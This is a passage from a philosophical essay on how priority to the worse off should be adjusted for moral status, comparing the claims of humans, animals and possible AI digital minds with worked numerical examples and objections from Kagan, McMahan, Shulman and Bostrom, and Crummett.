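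Morreale also asks whether priority should depend on whole lives or on periods within them. In her example, a human lives for four periods and a dog for one. In outcome X, each has 10 units in every period, for totals of 40 and 10. In outcome Y, the human has 6.25 units per period and the dog has 25, so each has a total of 25. A prioritarian who looks at separate periods would choose X, not Y as Morreale says. If the square root is applied to each period, X scores 15.8 and Y scores 15.0, because all five periods in X are equally good. If it is applied to each life's total, X scores 9.5 and Y scores 10.0, so a prioritarian about whole lives would choose Y.

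A species-relative standard can remove this conflict because a maximum for lifetime welfare, unlike a status based on mental capacities, can take lifespan into account. If the best possible human life is four times as good as the best possible dog life because it lasts four times as long, the human and the dog are equally fortunate in X over their whole lives and in each period. This counts in favour of Vallentyne's fraction or Morreale's scale for anyone who cares about whole lives but does not think a mouse is badly off merely because mice die young.

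### Four cases

The table applies three of these standards to four individuals and shows each one's welfare as a fraction of the best available to them under each standard. As before, the maximum is 10 for a mouse and 100 for a typical human. The disabled human has a welfare of 9 and was born with capacities that allow at most 10. The last two rows describe the same mouse before and after a treatment that raises its maximum to 100. All the numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how well anyone's life goes.

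| Individual | Highest capacities so far | Native potential | Species norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented mouse at 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Suffering mouse at 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Disabled human at 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Enhanceable mouse at 9, untreated | 0.9 | 0.9 or 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Enhanceable mouse at 9, treated | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

McMahan favours the native-potential standard, and Morreale favours the species norm. Faria describes Vallentyne's solution as using an individual's cognitive capacities. This gives the figures in the first column unless the individual has lost capacities.

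The three standards give the same results for the two ordinary mice. The contented mouse is nearly as well off as it could be, and the suffering mouse is very badly off. McMahan observes that some animals are very badly off even relative to their own capacities, yet we do not think justice gives us special duties to aid them. He thinks the most plausible theories limit justice to beings with certain psychological capacities, which would leave most animals covered only by the duty of beneficence. Vallentyne and Kagan, by contrast, include animals in their distributive principles, so on their views the suffering mouse has a distributive claim.

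The standards give different results for the disabled human. McMahan discusses only people born with cognitive disabilities so severe that they lack self-consciousness and barely respond to other people, and he says that none of his claims apply to mild or moderate disabilities. Someone with so severe a disability may have little welfare and still be close to the most that their capacities and native potential allow. A standard based on those capacities then implies that the person, like the contented mouse, is not badly off. The disability helps set this standard, so it cannot itself count as a shortfall.

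To many people this seems plainly wrong. McMahan illustrates the objection with two infants who cannot develop any further. One has suffered brain damage, and the other was born with equally limited capacities and potential. It seems arbitrary to call only the first infant unfortunate. McMahan replies by supposing that doctors could give one of them normal capacities, either by repairing the first infant's brain or by adding to the second's. He thinks repair would be more important, because the first infant has fallen from a higher condition and the second "simply is what it is".

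This reply is not decisive, because people may care more about reversing a loss than about providing an equal gain, even when both potential recipients are badly off. If doctors could help only the second infant, helping would still seem important. McMahan's comparison with animals is a stronger argument, since low innate capacities limit animals' welfare in the same way.

He also denies that his conclusion permits neglect. People with very severe disabilities depend entirely on others, and they are unfortunate if carers fail to meet their needs. Beneficence requires everyone to give these people's interests due weight. Parents and siblings have special reasons to care for them, and other people have reasons to respect those commitments. These are all reasons for good care, but they don't imply that people with such disabilities have an especially strong distributive claim.

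Others respond by changing the standard. McMahan already allows some comparison with others. He says that if everyone else became far more intelligent overnight, someone left behind would be unfortunate, partly because they measure themselves against other people. He thinks this does not apply to people with the most severe disabilities, because they cannot identify with a group in that way. Grau, in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, argues that because McMahan allows for comparison in his later account of deprivation, he should also leave room for species. Under the species norm, the disabled human at 9 has only nine per cent of what is typically possible for humans and is badly off. But anyone who adopts this norm must also address the Superchimp case.

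Another possible standard is a broader notion of potential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes Russell DiSilvestro's view that all human beings have the capacity to acquire the cognitive capacities that ground full moral status. Even the most severely impaired have it, if some future technology could give them those cognitive capacities. DiSilvestro's claim is about moral status, but on the same idea the disabled human's potential would be far higher than their present capacities, so they would count as unfortunate.

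The enhanceable mouse is a problem for this answer. If a possible treatment gives the disabled human a higher potential, it seems to do the same for an animal that could receive a similar treatment. The untreated mouse's fraction then falls from 0.9 to 0.09, so even contented mice count as badly off. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan says the possibility of genetic enhancement worsens some of the problems of consistency between common beliefs about animals and common beliefs about humans with limited capacities.

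To avoid this result, we could count only potential already present in an individual's own body. McMahan tries this, but he does not know how to distinguish awakening an existing potential from adding a new one, and he leaves the problem unsolved. If eye transplants were routine, we would readily say that people born blind because of defective eyes had the potential to see. A drug that supplies a chemical missing from the brain also seems to awaken an existing potential, whereas grafting on new brain tissue seems to add something.

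Lohmar tentatively counts only available technology when determining the range of welfare open to a being. He grants that mice might live for centuries in extreme pleasure if someone built a suitable machine, but he does not think this remote possibility enlarges their range. This is a sensible way to measure what mice can now achieve. If it were also used to judge how fortunate they are, however, contented mice could become badly off on the day a treatment became available, even if no mouse had received it.

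Treating the mouse creates another problem. Suppose the treatment raises the mouse's maximum welfare from 10 to 100 and its actual welfare from 9 to 20. The mouse gains 11 units, but its welfare as a fraction of its maximum falls from 0.9 to 0.2. A prioritarian who summed g(fortune) would have to conclude that the treatment made the outcome worse, although nobody lost welfare. McMahan accepts that someone whose capacity rose while their welfare stayed the same would be worse off in his sense. He can still deny that the treatment made the outcome worse if he uses fortune to identify who has a claim and welfare to judge whether a change is an improvement.

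The relative level can produce the same result if a being's status changes. If the treatment raised the mouse's status from 0.1 to 1, its score under the curve −1/w would fall from −0.0011 to −0.05. The formula satisfies the strong Pareto principle only when each being's status is the same in the outcomes compared.

### When capacity and status give the same ranking

If everyone's maximum welfare is proportional to their status, measuring by capacity and measuring by status give the same ranking of who is worse off. For example, if a human has status 1 and maximum welfare 100, and a mouse has status 0.1 and maximum welfare 10, each being's relative level is 100 times its fortune. A rule that always helped the worst off first would therefore choose the same individual under either measure.

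A prioritarian must also decide how to measure benefits. In Vallentyne's example, one extra unit of welfare raises the mouse's fortune from 0.5 to 1, but the human's only from 0.5 to 0.505. The mouse gains a hundred times as much fortune as the human. Adding up g(w/C), where C is a being's maximum welfare, therefore has the same defect as dividing by status without multiplying by it afterwards.

To match the relative level, we have to multiply by the maximum again and add up

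C × g(w/C).

With the power curves, this ranks outcomes as the relative level does whenever C is proportional to s. Morreale's scale gives the same ranking only if the discount for animals matches their lower potential. In this example, the weight for mice based on sympathy would have to be exactly a tenth, which is not guaranteed.

Vallentyne's view of equality raises the same question. He argues in his interview that benefits for individuals who remain below the average should go wherever they produce the largest total. He would rather give two units to each of two such people than three units to one person who is worse off. Between a human and a mouse who are both below average in fortune, this rule would nearly always favour the mouse if we also measured benefits in fortune. If we measured benefits in welfare, it would favour whichever of them could gain more welfare. So even someone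 who uses fortune to judge who is badly off has reason to measure benefits in welfare.

The rankings diverge when status and capacity are not proportional, as with the disabled human. Elmore (2022) notes in *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less* that Kagan gives such humans a higher status than animals with similar minds because of the capacities they could have had. If the human at 9 had a status of 0.5, their relative level would be 18, well below the contented mouse's 90. This person could therefore be badly off by relative level, even though they are not by a standard based on actual capacities.

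The two approaches can also disagree about ordinary adults. Suppose one person has a welfare of 60 out of a possible 100, and another has 56 out of a possible 70. Their fortunes are 0.6 and 0.8, so the more gifted person counts as worse off despite having more welfare. If both have a status of 1, the less gifted person is worse off by relative level, as ordinary prioritarians would say. Someone who measures fortune could treat all rational agents as having the same capacity, but Faria objects in her Uehiro Centre post that nobody has found a non-arbitrary threshold for doing so. She points out that the capacities needed for moral agency also come in degrees.

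Below zero, dividing by capacity causes the same reversal as dividing by status. Measuring from the worst possible life does not help if that life is ten times worse for a human than for a mouse. If mice range from −10 to 10 and humans from −100 to 100, a mouse at −5 and a human at −50 are both a quarter of the way up their ranges. Morreale avoids negative fractions by setting the bottom of her scale at a life not worth living, but a mouse in agony then cannot score lower than one whose life is only slightly worse than nothing.

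## How the principle ranks claims of humans, animals and AI systems

To rank competing claims with a status-adjusted formula, we need to know how well off each individual is, how much each could benefit, what status each has, and how strong priority to the worse off should be. Welfare levels and benefits are largely matters of fact, though hard to establish across species. The strength of priority, γ, is a moral judgement and must be the same for everyone. Status is partly factual and partly moral. On Kagan's view it depends on what a being's mind can do, but we still have to judge how much each capacity counts. For AI systems, we must first decide whether they count at all.

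### Six individuals

The table compares the claims of two humans, two animals and two AI systems to a one-unit benefit at γ = 1. All the numbers are invented, on the assumption that both AI systems have welfare.

| Individual | Welfare | Status | Claim at equal status | Claim with outside weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable human | 40 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Badly off human | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
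| Pig | 8 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Mouse | 4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Modest AI system | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| AI system of higher status than humans | 80 | 2 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |

If all have equal status, claims rank from the lowest welfare to the highest, so the mouse comes first and the badly off human fourth, behind both animals and the modest AI system. With the outside weight, the badly off human comes first, with a claim twice as strong as the pig's. The comfortable human, the mouse and the higher-status AI system tie, because each has 40 units of welfare per unit of status. At γ = 1, the relative level gives the same figures.

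(These are rates for a very small benefit. A whole unit is worth slightly less, especially to the mouse, whose welfare it would raise by a quarter. The exact values are 0.0247 for the comfortable human, 0.0223 for the mouse and 0.0248 for the higher-status AI system, so the tie is not quite perfect.)

Stronger priority changes the order. The next table gives each claim as a multiple of the comfortable human's.

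| Individual | Outside weight, γ = 1 | Outside weight, γ = 2 | Outside weight, γ = 3 | Relative level, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable human | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Badly off human | 4 | 16 | 64 | 16 |
| Pig | 2 | 10 | 50 | 4 |
| Mouse | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Modest AI system | 1.6 | 12.8 | 102 | 2.6 |
| AI system of higher status than humans | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

As γ rises, status has less effect under the outside weight. The mouse's claim starts equal to the comfortable human's and becomes ten times as strong. The modest AI system's claim overtakes the pig's at a γ of about 1.5 and the badly off human's at about 2.3, and the mouse's claim overtakes the badly off human's at about 2.5. Under the relative level, the order stays the same at every γ, but the gaps grow.

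So far everyone has stood to gain the same amount. Suppose the money that would give the badly off human one unit could instead give the pig three by paying for better housing. With the outside weight at γ = 1, the pig's three units are worth 0.127 and the human's one unit 0.095, so the pig comes first. The pig would come first with any gain above about 2.2 units. The higher-status AI system, though eight times as well off as the badly off human, would need a gain of about four units to come first.

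### What research on animals can supply

The most obvious source of real numbers is Rethink Priorities, which estimated the momentary welfare ranges of eleven farmed species as fractions of the human range. It reviewed the scientific literature for more than 100 traits that might indicate how intense an animal's pleasures and pains can be, and combined the results in several models. Its median estimates are 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens, 0.089 for carp and 0.002 for silkworms. These estimates are very uncertain, and for pigs the 5th percentile is 0.005 and the 95th is 1.031.

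The organisation calls these figures placeholders. Bob Fischer, who worked on them, wrote in a June 2026 comment on the critical post *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* that he had never taken the precise numbers all that seriously. He expected some corrections to lower the estimates and others to raise them, for instance for fish and flies, which scientists have studied too little.

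A prioritarian needs to know how well off an animal is, which cannot be determined from even a precise welfare range. Rethink Priorities illustrates this with an invented example in which humans range from −50 to 50 and chickens from −5 to 5. A hen in a conventional cage might be halfway down the negative part of her range, at −2.5, and a hen in a cage-free system a quarter of the way down, at −1.25. Moving from the cage to the cage-free system would then be worth 1.25 units to the hen. A utilitarian needs only that difference, but a prioritarian also needs to know that she started at −2.5, which depends on an assessment of hens' lives and on where zero is.

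The ranges also bear on Kagan's assumption that animals have much less welfare than people. Fischer argues in *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results* that if welfare consists only of pleasure and pain, it should not be surprising if chickens and humans have the same range. A more sophisticated mind might distinguish 99 grades of pain where a simpler one distinguishes three, without its worst pain being any worse. If minds work this way, many animals have low momentary welfare because of how they live rather than because they have a smaller capacity for welfare.

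None of this research measures status. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* lists four assumptions: unitarianism, utilitarianism, hedonism and a symmetry between good and bad experiences. Because the project assumes unitarianism, the pig's 0.515 is not a value of s. The organisation grants that someone who rejects unitarianism could reasonably discount its estimates, but it does not say by how much, and it thinks hierarchy is very hard to defend.

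Kagan bases status on psychological capacities. Brouwer and van der Deijl explain that these capacities might matter because they make more welfare possible or because they make a being more of an agent. Kagan thinks it makes little practical difference which reason is right, particularly if welfare is more than pleasure and pain, and he wants an account that allows for both. He also lets what a being could become, or could have been, raise its status. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* quotes his examples of these capacities, which include abstract thought, creativity, long-term planning, self-awareness, normative evaluation and self-governance. Most of these have no direct connection with how intensely an animal can suffer.

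Nobody has a way to turn a list of a being's mental capacities into a number for its moral status. Even a complete description of a pig's mind would still leave open whether the pig's status is 0.4 or 0.04. The philosopher Jean Kazez asks how to rank a bowerbird that excels in artistic ability, a crow that excels in intelligence and a wolf that excels in sociability. Kagan concedes that a single scale may be an oversimplification but thinks we are justified in using one for now.

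Asking people directly does not help much either. Rethink Priorities' *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status* describes two informal surveys that asked how many animals are worth as much as one human. The median answer for pigs was 35 in the first survey (50 respondents) and 5 in the second (263 respondents). When Rethink Priorities put the question to 490 people, many rated animals equal to humans, many others would not trade a human life for any number of animals, and the rest fell across an enormous range in between. And someone who answers "35 pigs" may believe that pigs have a low status, have little welfare, or die young.

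Kagan proposes a more careful test. He would not give up one day of his life as a person for an extra lifetime as a fly, and infers that a fly's life contains less than a ten-thousandth of the welfare in a person's. But this test measures only welfare. Status makes no difference to what it would be like to live as a fly, so imagining that life cannot show how much the fly's welfare counts.

### Sentience, agency and the thermostat

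Few people who worry about distribution doubt that pigs have moral standing. The main doubt about AI systems is whether they have it, and philosophers disagree about what it requires. Rethink Priorities treats the view that sentience is enough as only slightly controversial. The view that agency is enough without sentience is much more controversial.

Kagan thinks a being can count morally without feeling anything. He defines beliefs and desires by what they do. A desire for something is a disposition to act in ways that tend to bring it about if one's beliefs are true. This definition does not require feeling, and he holds that permanently switching off HAL, the computer in *2001*, would wrong it. He also imagines robots from another planet that feel nothing but express deep concern for their offspring, and he takes that concern as a reason to count them morally.

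Brouwer and van der Deijl base their thermostat objection on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a thermostat is among the simplest believers. Its owner sets its goal, its sensor represents the temperature, and it acts when the reading differs from the goal. Moss seems to qualify too, since it grows away from the sun towards the damp places where it flourishes. Kagan denies that plants have standing, but his critics doubt that he is entitled to deny it. If the robots' anguish is only behaviour, anyone moved by it is in a sense being fooled.

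Kagan replied to Brouwer and van der Deijl in correspondence that an agent needs a certain complexity in how it represents the world and responds to varying circumstances. HAL would meet this requirement, while thermostats and plants would not. Brouwer and van der Deijl are not convinced that anyone can draw a principled line between levels of complexity. This is difficult because complexity comes in degrees, whereas a being either has standing or lacks it. A believer in hierarchy can make the problem less pressing by setting the line low and giving the simplest agents almost no status. A thermostat with a status of one in a billion would hardly ever affect a decision, though most people will still think that it should count for nothing.

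A being with moral standing has a distributive claim only if someone can benefit it. Kagan argues that a being whose only experience is of the colour blue, with no pleasure, pain or preference, would lack standing. Brouwer and van der Deijl answer that it might have standing, and even a right to life, but that nothing could make its life go better or worse. In a priority formula, the benefit to such a being is always zero, so it never has a claim, however low its welfare.

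An AI agent without feelings would have no welfare if welfare consists of pleasure and pain, but it could have a great deal if welfare consists of satisfied preferences. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that someone could build a mind whose preferences are very easy to satisfy, for example that there be at least fourteen stars, or that somebody press a certain red button at least once. A mind that wanted only the button pressed would be as well off as it could be once somebody pressed it. Some philosophers count only reasonable preferences, or only those a being endorses, but Shulman and Bostrom expect that designers could meet many such requirements too.

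Whether any existing AI system is sentient is unsettled. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say it is not obvious whether present or near-term systems are conscious to some degree. They add that many popular accounts of consciousness and moral status are consistent with some existing systems having a little of both. One of their reasons is that an AI agent could learn the behaviour that scientists use as evidence of pain in animals. If it were trained by reward in a virtual body, with sensors tied to negative reward, it could learn to cradle a damaged limb, plan to avoid damage and seek out virtual painkillers. They acknowledge that it might do all this and still lack some internal feature that matters. They also compared the largest models of the time, such as GPT-3, to mouse brains in computational scale. Today's models are far more capable,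 but capability is not in itself evidence of sentience.

In 2025 Rethink Priorities developed the Digital Consciousness Model, an early framework that combines different theories of consciousness to assess whether AI systems might matter morally. This approach is useful because the theories disagree. Developers may also change the answer. *Digital Minds*, a survey of research questions, notes that some influential AI researchers are trying to improve their systems by adding features that certain theories treat as markers of consciousness, such as a global workspace, through which specialised parts of a system share information.

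If such a model gave a language model a ten per cent chance of being conscious, we would still not know whether its life was going well or what its status was. A system that reasons and plans better than most people might score very high on Kagan's list of capacities. But the philosopher Elizabeth Harman has suggested that some properties raise a being's status only in combination with others. If abstract thought counts only in a being that can also feel, the same system might have a high status or none, depending on whether it can feel, which nobody can yet establish. The modest AI system's status of 0.2 therefore covers a much wider range of possibilities than the pig's 0.4.

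### Keeping the uncertainties apart

The essay *Why digital minds could be a big deal* distinguishes AI systems that are moral patients from digital minds, which it defines as systems for which there is enough evidence of moral patienthood to be worth acting on. A formula for ranking claims similarly needs to treat the chance that a system has moral standing, its moral status and its welfare as three separate quantities.

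The simplest approach is to multiply the claim a system would have if it had standing by the probability that it has standing. Suppose the modest AI system has a one in ten chance of having standing, and that if it does, its welfare is 5 and its status 0.2. With the outside weight and γ = 1, its expected claim is 0.1 × 0.04, or 0.004, which is less than a sixth of the comfortable human's. At γ = 2 it is 0.0008, about 1.3 times the comfortable human's. When the priority given to the worse off is strong, even a small chance that a badly off AI system has standing can give it a larger expected claim than a person who is doing well.

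Another option is to apply the probability to welfare, treating a one in ten chance of 5 units as half a unit. This is harmless for a utilitarian, but for a prioritarian it has the same defect as the inside weight, because it makes the system look worse off the less likely it is to be sentient. At γ = 2, the claim rises to 0.08, ten times what it would be if the system certainly had standing.

This mistake is easy to make with published welfare ranges, because Rethink Priorities has already adjusted its main estimates for the probability of sentience. The silkworm's figure is so low partly because silkworms may feel nothing. That doubt should weaken a silkworm's claim, but putting the adjusted figure into a priority function makes the silkworm look extremely badly off. A prioritarian should use the estimates that assume sentience and apply the probability afterwards. Rethink Priorities recommends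 discounting separately for the probability of sentience and for status.

Treating doubtful standing as low status works for the outside weight, where both simply multiply the claim, but not for the relative level. At γ = 2, the relative level squares status, so reducing the AI system's status from 0.2 to 0.02 to reflect a one in ten chance of standing would cut its claim to a hundredth, when it should fall only to a tenth.

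Uncertainty about how well off a being is usually strengthens its expected claim. Suppose the modest AI system certainly has standing, but its welfare is equally likely to be 2 or 8, for an average of 5. With the outside weight at γ = 1, its claim would be 0.1 in the first case and 0.025 in the second. The average is 0.0625, compared with 0.04 for a system known to be at 5. At γ = 2, the average is more than three times the claim of a system known to be at 5. The possibility that the system is very badly off outweighs the equal possibility that it is doing better, because the priority curve is much steeper at the bottom. Some prioritarians apply the curve to a being's expected welfare instead, and they would treat this system as if it were at 5.

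Uncertainty about status is harder to handle, because it is partly uncertainty about which moral theory is true. Suppose someone gives unitarianism a 20 per cent chance and otherwise thinks the AI system's status is 0.2. If a human counts for 1 on both theories, the system's expected status is 0.36. But we could equally fix the system's weight at 1. A human then counts for 1 if unitarianism is true and 5 if it is not, which averages 4.2, so the system is worth 0.24 of a human. The answer depends on whose weight we fix, and neither theory gives us a way to choose. Most of us would find it more natural to fix the human's weight, but a unitarian might think that hierarchy undervalues animals and AI systems without accepting that it values humans correctly.

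These uncertainties are also connected. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of having no standing, an 8 per cent chance of being an unfeeling agent with most of its preferences satisfied (welfare 20, status 0.2), and a 2 per cent chance of being sentient and suffering a good deal of frustration (welfare 2, status 0.5). At γ = 1, calculating the claim in each case and weighting it by its probability gives an expected claim of 0.0058, of which 0.005 comes from the last and least likely case. Averaging welfare and status first would give only 0.0016. When the possibilities differ this much, it is safer to rank claims within each one before combining them.

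### Beings with a higher status than humans

If status rises with psychological capacities, as Kagan argues, a being with capacities far beyond ours could have a status above 1. At a welfare of 10 and γ = 1, a being with a status of 2 has a claim of 0.2, twice that of a human with the same welfare. Under the outside weight, its claim is twice as strong at every γ. Under the relative level, its claim is four times as strong at γ = 2, because 10 units of welfare is a worse life for a being of that status than for a human.

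*For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* treats this as the least worrying of three troubling implications. Kagan finds the possibility humbling but not unacceptable. Brouwer and van der Deijl report that he also rejects the objection that such beings could enslave us, and they agree. A stronger claim to a benefit does not entitle a being to take it by force, just as a person's higher status does not entitle them to be cruel to a pig.

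The distributive implications are still uncomfortable. Suppose that the best possible human life has a welfare of 100, that a human has reached it, and that a being with a status of 2 is at 150, higher than any human could reach. Under the relative level, this being still has the stronger claim, because its welfare divided by its status is only 75. Under the outside weight, it has the stronger claim at γ = 1 but not at γ = 2.

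The case looks worse if the gap in status is as large as the one between humans and mice. Kagan wants to say that a contented mouse can't complain merely because people have far more welfare. A being with a status of 10 could say the same about a contented human. If its welfare were 700 and the human's were 80, the being would get priority because its relative level would be lower. Someone who finds it absurd to give contented mice priority, but thinks humans should come before a being with nearly nine times their welfare, has to explain the difference without appealing to status.

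One way to resist is to deny that any status is higher than ours. Shulman and Bostrom report that some philosophers attribute to humans a "full moral status" that nothing can exceed. In the formulas, this caps s at 1, which would halve the claim of the AI system at 80 under the outside weight. The cap needs a justification. Kagan considers a related view, on which status rises through the animal kingdom and levels off across the range of normal human abilities, and finds it hard to see what could be so special about that range. Shulman and Bostrom similarly doubt that human-sized minds are the best at generating moral status. They note that much of the human brain processes fine visual detail, yet blind people have the same moral status as everyone else.

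A defender of the cap could answer that full status depends on a capacity one either has or lacks, such as the ability to act for moral reasons. But they would then need to explain why degrees of capacity matter among animals, lower on the scale, if only a threshold matters at the top. Unitarians avoid this problem because they place no being above or below humans in moral status.

As Shulman and Bostrom describe it, Nicholas Agar's argument is that humans have reason to oppose creating "posthumans" with some combination of greater status, power and potential for well-being, because the posthumans' claims could override ours. He does not deny that such claims would be genuine.

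### Sharing resources with digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways a digital mind could have a stronger claim than any human. It could be a super-patient, with superhuman moral status, or a super-beneficiary, which is more efficient than any human at turning resources into welfare, perhaps because it costs little to run, feels pleasure more intensely or lives through years of experience in a day. They focus on super-beneficiaries because the idea is less controversial and does not depend on a hierarchy of moral status.

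According to Shulman and Bostrom, a utilitarian who shared the world with super-beneficiaries would have to give them all resources and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. Prioritarians can partly avoid this conclusion, because a super-beneficiary soon becomes well off, which weakens its claim. To see how far this defence goes, suppose that one human and one digital mind share a stock of resources, and that each one's welfare is proportional to the resources it gets. The table shows how much the digital mind should receive for each unit the human gets, using the outside weight.

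| Digital mind | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human status, 100 times as efficient | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Status 2, as efficient as a human | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |

At γ = 1, efficiency does not affect the allocation, and the super-beneficiary gets the same resources as the human. At γ = 2, it gets a tenth as much as the human and is still ten times as well off. Only prioritarians with a γ below 1 have to give it more resources than they give the human. The super-patient gets more than the human at every strength of priority, and under the relative level it always gets exactly twice as much. Prioritarians therefore have more reason to worry about super-patients than utilitarian worries about super-beneficiaries would suggest.

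This defence works against one very efficient mind, but not against a large number of minds. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the two. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but one reason they give for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds could multiply until they greatly outnumber us. The difference hardly matters to a utilitarian, who counts only total welfare, but it matters a great deal to a prioritarian. Concentrating welfare in one individual weakens that individual's claim to more, while spreading the same welfare over many leaves each with a strong claim.

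The strength of a digital mind's claim depends on whether its copies count as separate beings. At γ = 1 and human status, a further unit of welfare for one digital mind with a welfare of 80 has a weight of 1/80. If 80 copies have one unit each instead, a further unit for any of them has a weight of 1. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. A prioritarian has to settle that question before applying the formula.

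Short lives have a similar effect. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour deleting obsolete minds and replacing them with better ones, so that many digital minds would be psychologically mature but short-lived. They suggest that a being that dies young when it could have lived long might have an especially strong claim to more life. A prioritarian who looks at whole lives would agree. A digital mind that enjoys one unit of welfare per year and runs for a week ends with about 0.02 units, compared with 80 for a person who lives eighty years at the same rate. At equal status and γ = 1, its claim is over 4,000 times as strong. If it ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, it would experience about nineteen years in that week, and its claim would be only about four times as strong.

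Shulman and Bostrom consider a government that pays everyone a basic income to make up for jobs lost to AI, in a world where digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it as humans. As digital minds multiply, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead tried to give everyone an equal benefit, most of the money would go to digital minds, because keeping a human alive for one more day might cost as much as keeping a digital mind alive for a year. Strong priority for the worse off would slow this process, because hungry humans would have very urgent claims, but would not stop it if the digital minds were also badly off. Shulman and Bostrom think avoiding this outcome requires some mixture of favouring humans and limiting how fast digital minds can reproduce.

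Giving digital minds a low status would also protect humans, but that alone would not justify it. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. A faithful emulation of a human brain would then have a status of 1. The proposal still allows minds with different capacities to rank differently, and Shulman and Bostrom stress that some digital minds would differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat.

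They suggest a compromise. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent, a utilitarian would get nearly everything they wanted. Humans might still be more than 90 per cent as satisfied as if they had kept everything, because an economy of digital minds would be so rich. A prioritarian with a γ of 1 could reach the same division without compromising if there were 9,999 digital minds of human status for every human.

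In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman add claims that do not depend on how badly off anyone is. For example, AI systems that people restrict for public safety may be owed compensation, and so may those that greatly benefit others. None of the formulas covers such debts. They also suggest minimum shares for humanity, which they regard as plausible but progressively harder to defend. Everyone should have access to at least a fantastically good life, everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and existing humanity should control a significant fraction of the total, such as 10 per cent. On the logarithmic curve, with equal status, 10 per cent would be more than humanity's fair share if there were more than nine digital minds for each human.

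## Whether the intuition about mice shows a difference in status

Kagan's case for adjusting priority by status rests on the judgement that the gap in welfare between mice and people is not unjust. Crummett shares this judgement but doubts that a difference in status explains it. He tests the explanation on beings that Kagan must treat as equal in status, though some are far better off than others. If people find those gaps just as acceptable, the judgement about mice is weak evidence of a hierarchy of moral status.

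### Elves and humans

Suppose an elf has a mind like ours but lives for 800 years, while a human lives for 80, and each year of either life contains one unit of welfare. Kagan bases status on psychological capacities, so he must give the elf and the human roughly the same status. If welfare is measured over whole lives, the human's claim to a small benefit is ten times as strong as the elf's at γ = 1, and a hundred times as strong at γ = 2. Adding status to the formula doesn't change these ratios, because equal statuses cancel out.

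Egalitarians and desertists should also favour the humans, who are much worse off and no less deserving. Yet Crummett observes that people who enjoy these stories do not think elves owe humans strong priority. Series such as *The Witcher* and *Dragon Age* generally portray discrimination in favour of humans as something like racism.

Crummett then imagines an elven philosopher who has read part of Kagan's book. The elf reasons that other elves would be outraged if poor elves died at only eighty, so if humans had the same status as elves, elves would have to give human interests massive priority. The elf thinks they obviously don't have to, and that even humans recognise this when they read about elves, so humans must have a lower status. This is Kagan's argument about mice with humans in place of the mice. Few humans will accept that they have a lower status than elves, but it seems just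 as wrong to conclude that elves must give humans massive priority.

Kagan rejects as unmotivated the suggestion that distributive claims arise only within a species, and Crummett has a case against it. Suppose elves lived longer only because society gave them resources that it arbitrarily denied to humans. The gap would then seem seriously unjust, even though it would still be between two species.

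### Mice and Greenland sharks

For readers who distrust hypothetical cases, Crummett offers a real one. Greenland sharks live for an estimated three to five hundred years, and mice for a year or two. He again supposes that the two have about equally complex minds, though he thinks another long-lived animal could replace the shark if they don't. Mice may also have worse lives from day to day, since prey animals are probably frightened more often. The sharks could then be hundreds of times as well off as the mice.

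Few people think we should leave out fancy cheese for mice to make up for their short lives. Crummett also imagines a zookeeper who can improve either the mice's enclosure or the sharks', where the sharks would benefit much more. Few would see a strong reason to choose the mice, but prioritarianism about whole lives implies that there is one. If a mouse's lifetime welfare is 2 and a shark's is 400, the shark's benefit must be about 200 times as large as the mouse's to outweigh it at γ = 1, and still about 14 times as large at γ = 1/2.

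Kagan might answer that mice and sharks both have a low status, so their distributive claims are weak and we hardly notice them. Crummett replies that intense suffering in a mouse still seems fairly serious. If so, a huge gap between mice and sharks should seem at least fairly objectionable, unless status affects distributive claims much more than it affects the importance of suffering, and he sees no reason why it should. Some of the formulas do have this effect. Applying status twice at γ = 2 reduces a mouse's claim to a thousandth, although its welfare is discounted only to a tenth when distribution is ignored. But this helps Kagan's answer only in the cheese case. The zookeeper is choosing between two animals of the same status, and weakening both claims by the same factor does not change how they compare.

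### Natural and social causes

Crummett thinks people tend to discount a gap in welfare when natural forces, rather than moral agents, have caused it. The difference in life expectancy between Black and white Americans is objectionable because systemic racism causes it. The difference in life expectancy between people with good genes and people with bad ones bothers people much less, though for all he knows it is larger. He suspects that Kagan's example of badly off women and well-off men is so troubling partly because real gaps of this kind result from sexism. The gap between mice and people, like the one between humans and elves, is natural.

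Political philosophers disagree about whether this tendency is justified. Luck egalitarians, such as G. A. Cohen, want to remove the influence of brute luck, meaning factors beyond people's control that leave them worse off than others. Most of them think it makes no difference whether someone is worse off because of oppression or a lack of talent. So they should find it very troubling that humans live shorter lives than elves. Persson takes a similar view of mice, arguing that animals did nothing to be born into their species.

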